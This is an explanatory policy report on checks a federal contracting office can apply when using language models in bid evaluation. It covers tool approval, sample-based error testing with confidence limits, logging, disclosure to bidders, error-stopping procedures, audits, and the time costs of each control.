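Outsiders catch only some of a model's mistakes, so a contracting office needs its own checks. The table lists nine checks in the order an office would apply them, though no single policy contains them all.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Sign that it isn't working | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify each task | A tool meant for finding pages ends up judging bids | A meeting before the RFP goes out | Every task lands in the lowest-risk class | OMB, for high-impact AI; experts propose grading other uses |
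| 2. Approve the tool and version | Evaluators use an untested model, or different versions for different bids | Negotiating terms; waiting for new features | The log shows a version nobody approved | Policy requires security approval; fixing the version is an inference |
| 3. Test on closed purchases | Nobody knows how often the tool is wrong | About 30 hours to check 300 findings | Reviewers find more errors than the test predicted | OMB, for high-impact AI; experts propose it more widely |
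| 4. Tell bidders | Companies can't question a use they don't know about | Questions, and perhaps protests, before bids are due | The log shows tasks the RFP didn't mention | Experts; a few defence offices do it |
| 5. Keep trials off live bids | Experimental output reaches evaluators | Slower learning | Someone outside the board has opened live proposals | Nobody; an inference from the TRAX ruling |
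| 6. Log prompts and outputs | Nobody can trace a false finding | Storage, and more for lawyers to read | Staff can't retrieve the history of a finding picked at random | Army policy |
| 7. Tie each finding to a page | Invented or misread facts | Minutes per finding | Cited pages don't support the findings | Experts |
| 8. Record the human decision | Evaluators approve drafts without judging them | A sentence per finding | Reviewers accept everything | The FAR, for the award decision; experts, for each finding |
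| 9. Stop and correct | One fault spreads to other bids or awards | Delay, and staff who can finish by hand | The same kind of error returns | OMB, for high-impact AI; the detailed steps are an inference |

### Classifying the task and approving the tool

The contracting officer and selection authority can classify the work by listing what a model may and may not do. For example, they might let it search the proposals but not draft weaknesses. George Mason University suggests starting with lower-risk tasks such as compliance checks and data extraction. It also counts proposal summaries as lower-risk, but they are riskier than that because a summary can omit a feature that would have earned a strength.

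Officials have a reason to classify uses too low, since a high-impact label brings extra work. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm (2026) reviewed civilian agencies' published lists of AI uses and found more than 50 entries involving language models or similar AI in procurement or administrative work. Agencies had labelled only one of them high-impact. In June 2026 the VA's inspector general criticised the department's leaders for not labelling its chatbot, VA GPT, high-impact. The leaders had "equated use of AI chat tools to using a search engine".

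Timm, who represents contractors, has no doubt that using AI to evaluate bids is high-impact. OMB's definition is less clear, but an office can apply the safeguards without settling the question. Timm also says that the Defense Department is exempt from OMB's 2025 memoranda, but Vought exempts it only from particular duties in M-25-21.

Some tasks don't need a language model. In GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026), a panel of 11 outside experts suggested that simple rule-based software could check proposals for eligibility and length. One panellist added that the software should list each violation for a person to review. These were the panellists' views, not GAO's.

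Each approval should cover a specific model version, set of instructions and task. Tillipman argues in *Abdicated Judgment* that agencies also need contract rights to understand how a tool applies the solicitation's criteria and to question or override its output. She concedes that agencies often lack the leverage to get these rights because they buy on standard commercial terms. An office that can't change the terms of GenAI.mil can still decide not to use it to draft findings.

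### Testing on closed purchases

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), OMB's guidance on buying AI calls for test data that the vendor cannot see and that closely resembles the data in real use. Proposals from finished competitions suit this purpose well, but they still contain trade secrets, so the office should run the test in a system authorised to hold bids.

The office could take 30 typical closed purchases and have the tool draft findings on the proposals, using the same instructions evaluators will use. The office would then draw ten findings at random from each purchase and have people check all 300 against the cited pages and the solicitations.

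Suppose they find no errors. If the tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 per cent, and it is smaller at higher error rates. The office can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent.

| Errors found in 300 findings | True rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
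|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

Dividing 3 by the number of findings gives nearly the same limit for a clean sample of any reasonable size. With 60 clean findings, the limit is about 5 per cent, and an office would need about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

A clean test does not justify skipping review. Even at an error rate of 1 per cent, 200 findings would contain two false ones on average. If the people checking the sample catch only 80 per cent of errors, the limit rises from 1.0 to about 1.2 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the sample should come from many purchases. If all 300 findings came from three proposals, the test could easily miss a fault that affects one proposal in ten.

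This test counts false findings but not omissions. To measure those, the office can take strengths and weaknesses that earlier boards recorded, confirm that they were sound, and count how many the tool also lists. One of GAO's panellists similarly advised agencies to test AI-assisted work against the results of their current methods.

The 1 per cent limit applies only to documents like those in the test. An office that tested a tool on typed proposals for base maintenance has learned little about how accurately it reads scanned radar drawings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had this problem with software that identifies storm damage from images. Its officials told GAO that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images.

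### When the vendor updates the model

The test result also applies only to the version tested. A new version may be better on average and still make a mistake the old one didn't, such as misreading a staffing table. Officials at the government's standards institute told GAO that no well-defined, universal AI tests exist, so the vendor's own test scores are unlikely to show whether a new version makes such mistakes. The General Services Administration runs its own tests on the models it offers other agencies, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices.

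An office should ask the vendor for notice of updates and access to the old version until the current competition ends. If the office runs Alder's proposal through one version and Birch's through another, a difference in their findings might come from the software. If the vendor withdraws the old version partway through, the board can finish the evaluation by hand, or test the new version and run every bid through it again. A new test is also needed after a change to the instructions or search settings, since either can alter the findings.

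Before the next purchase, the office should run the new version on the old test proposals to compare it directly with the previous version. It should also run it on some fresh proposals, because staff may have adjusted the instructions so closely to the familiar ones that the tool does worse on others.

Testing this often can take more time than the tool saves. At six minutes a finding, 300 findings take 30 hours to check. Testing after each of six updates a year would take 180 hours, while an office that ran four evaluations and saved 30 hours on each would save 120. A command should therefore run each large test once for all its offices. Each office could then check 60 findings from its own kind of purchase, which would take six hours and be enough to catch a serious fault.

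The right to test has to be in the contract. GAO reported that another part of the emergency agency bought AI through an existing contract to meet a deadline, then could not require the vendor to test the product after award.

### Telling bidders and keeping trials separate

By July 2026 Timm had found only a handful of solicitations, all from defence agencies, that warned bidders AI might help evaluate their proposals. One of GAO's panellists said agencies should tell applicants when AI helps review their material.

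The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the UK government's *PPN 017 (PA 2023)* is mainly about using AI to write bids and contains little on using it to evaluate them. The guidance gives central departments optional questions to put to bidders, for information only. It excludes "special regime" contracts, a legal category that includes defence and security contracts.

A useful notice in the solicitation could be brief: "The board may use a language model to locate passages in proposals. It will not use one to draft findings or assign ratings. The agency will keep all prompts and output." A statement that AI "may assist" with the evaluation would commit the office to less but tell bidders almost nothing. The specific notice carries some risk, because the board would depart from its own solicitation if it later used a model to draft findings.

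At White Sands, experimental reports reached evaluators. To prevent this, offices should run trials in a separate system with access only to closed purchases. They should wait to try a tool on a recent competition until the award is final and any protest is over.

### Keeping records that someone else can follow

The Department of the Army's policy *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) requires the owners of AI systems to capture prompts, outputs and later revisions. Under one paragraph, they must retain all user interactions as official records, but under another they must identify which parts qualify. To avoid doubt, a contracting office should treat everything from a live evaluation as a record.

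The memorandum applies to Army organisations and puts the duty on the system's owner. The department as a whole runs GenAI.mil, so an Army office that uses it needs to find out who keeps the chat history and for how long.

*Mapping Prompt Engineering to DoD Cyber and AI Governance*, the Department of Defense's guidance for its software teams, recommends recording who wrote a prompt, when, why and for which model. For an evaluation, the log should also identify the model version, the proposal files and the latest amendment to the RFP.

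A good test of such records, proposed by Smalley in *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*, is whether the agency could explain a decision from six months ago if asked without warning. Smalley works for a defence AI company, which may benefit from demand for such records, but the test takes little effort. Once a month, a manager can pick a finding at random and ask for its history.

Logs give a protester's lawyers more evidence to use. A prompt such as "find reasons to mark Alder down" would look very bad for the agency in court. But a log can also show that an evaluator rejected a model's false claim. Without the log, the agency would have only the evaluator's memory as evidence.

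Tillipman would require a tool to give readable reasons that match the solicitation's criteria and link to the proposal's content. Evaluators should be able to reject the substance of its output, not just make cosmetic edits. A page link can't support a finding that something is missing from the proposal, so the evaluator should instead record which volumes she read and what she searched for.

National Law Review lists warning signs that a board has relied on AI drafting, including stock phrases such as "lacks sufficient detail" and nearly identical text about several bidders. Human evaluators write this way too, so these signs are a reason to check the log but don't prove that the board used AI.

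The evaluator's reasons have to be her own. Some models display "reasoning" before they answer, but PubKGroup warns that this probably can't replace an official's documented judgement.

The Defense Department has a more specific rule for its press offices. According to ExecutiveGov, under the department's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its organisations should plan how staff will oversee and approve AI output before using AI to write public releases. A similar instruction for contracting would give evaluation boards a common standard.

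### Stopping after an error

Vought requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs poorly, and to stop using it if they can't reduce the risk enough. He leaves the threshold to them, and an office can set one from its test results. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, a batch of 200 findings will contain six or more false ones less than 2 per cent of the time, so six is a reasonable point at which to suspend the tool. The office should also stop using it if a single false finding gets past review to the selection authority, because the review has failed.

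Suppose an evaluator discovers that the model misread page 31 and invented Alder's shortage of mechanics. She should save the log, stop using the model to draft findings, and look for the same error elsewhere. If the model can't read staffing tables, it may have misread Birch's too. The board then corrects every affected finding and notifies the selection authority of the corrections in writing. If the selection authority has already compared the bids, she has to compare them again.

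If the board corrects only the finding someone noticed, a rival could keep an undeserved strength. The board also has to be able to finish the evaluation without the tool. One of GAO's panellists recommended that agencies have contingency plans for this. That means leaving time in the schedule and keeping evaluators who can write findings themselves.

### Checks across many awards

An office that sees an error once may treat it as bad luck, even if other offices have seen the same one. Offices should therefore report each false finding that survives review. Each report should include the model version, the task, the wrong output, how someone noticed it and whether it affected an award. Reports should not count against the office that files them, or offices will file few of them.

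GAO found in April 2026 that the Defense Department did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases because its policies did not require it. The department agreed to change those policies. GAO's review also found a similar gap at the VA, which retired a suicide prevention tool in January 2023 because it did not improve enough on existing tools. Staff recorded no lessons for the VA's several similar projects to use.

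The department's Chief Digital and AI Officer, who leads its guidance on AI assurance under a Department of Defense directive, could collect the reports. Within the Army, the new Procurement Capability Advisory Board might collect them, since, according to McCreary and Stock, it oversees tools for the whole procurement life cycle.

Voluntary reports include only errors that someone noticed, and protest statistics are no substitute. In fiscal 2025 GAO upheld 14 per cent of the protests it decided on the merits, most often because the technical evaluation was unreasonable. Many other protests ended when agencies took corrective action, and agencies don't have to report why they took it.

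An audit team could instead draw three findings at random from each of 100 awards and compare them with the proposals. This would take about 30 hours, plus the time to obtain the files. It would give an error rate for the whole group, but only a rough check on each office. For an office that made ten of the awards, the team would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false finding if 10 per cent of the office's findings were false, but only a 45 per cent chance if 2 per cent were. The sample should include awards on which offices reported no AI use, in case an evaluator used it without reporting it.

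Inspectors general are well placed to run such audits. The inspectors general at the VA and the Agriculture Department examined their agencies' controls on AI in 2026, though neither audit sampled findings about bids. The Agriculture Department's inspector general warned that a poor inventory of AI uses increased the risk of unofficial use, according to Timm.

The Defense Department could also publish how many competitions used AI for each task, which models they used, and how many errors auditors found. These totals would not reveal anyone's bid. The department should report the sample size and checking method with them, because an error rate alone would make the offices that checked least carefully look the most accurate. Common definitions would also help, since the Federation of American Scientists argues that M-25-21 makes consistent implementation harder by giving agencies so much discretion.

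Even a legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee that an agency will do so. The Small Business Administration released its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026, years after the duty began. The agency was using machine learning to look for loan fraud from 2021 to 2023, but GAO found that officials believed they had nothing to report for those years after asking only the chief information officer's own staff.

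### Whether the controls use up the time saved

A contracting officer could reasonably object that this procedure takes up the time the tools were meant to save. One of GAO's panellists made a similar point about AI-drafted reports, which could contain so many errors that reviewing and correcting them would offset any gain. Slow approvals may also tempt evaluators to use a private chatbot, which would be worse than using an official one under light controls.

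Controls can prevent delays much longer than the ones they cause. A protest at GAO can hold up a contract for up to 100 days. But most awards draw no protest, so this argument is strong mainly for large, close competitions.

It is better to match the controls to the task. Vought likewise asks for risk management proportionate to the expected risk. The table uses invented hours for a purchase with eight bids and 200 findings, in which the command has already run the large test. Full controls add 12 hours: two for approval and disclosure, six for a local test and four for records.

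| Use | Controls | Hours by hand | Hours with tool and controls | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the requirements package | Approved tool, log, careful review | 100 | 68 | 32 |
| Check that required parts are present | The same, plus a test on bids with parts removed | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Locate passages | The same, plus disclosure and a test of missed passages | 40 | 31 | 9 |
| Compare the board's finished findings | The same as for locating passages | 12 | 6 | 6 |
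| Draft findings, with a second check on the ten that decide the award | All nine | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| Draft findings, with two checks on each | All nine | 50 | 52 | −2 |
| Score or rank bids | All nine, plus independent scores by people | 20 | 32 | −12 |

Using AI to draft the solicitation package saves the most time, and it needs the lightest controls because staff can correct mistakes before anyone bids. Using AI to score bids saves no time, because staff can check a score only by evaluating the bid themselves.

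Using the tool to draft findings is worthwhile only on a large evaluation. If a finding takes 15 minutes to write by hand and two people need a combined 12 minutes to check the tool's draft, the tool saves three minutes per finding. At that rate, the evaluation needs 240 findings to recover the 12 hours spent on controls. If one person checks every finding and a second checks only the ten most important, the break-even point falls to about 87 findings.

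Each office should replace these figures with its own. One of GAO's panellists suggested tracking staff time, the complexity of each task and the amount of human checking it needs, then using the results to decide where to adopt AI. The generator competition has two bids and perhaps 20 findings, which evaluators could write in five hours. The office should use a model to help draft that solicitation and a rule-based checker to look for missing forms, and the board should write its own findings.
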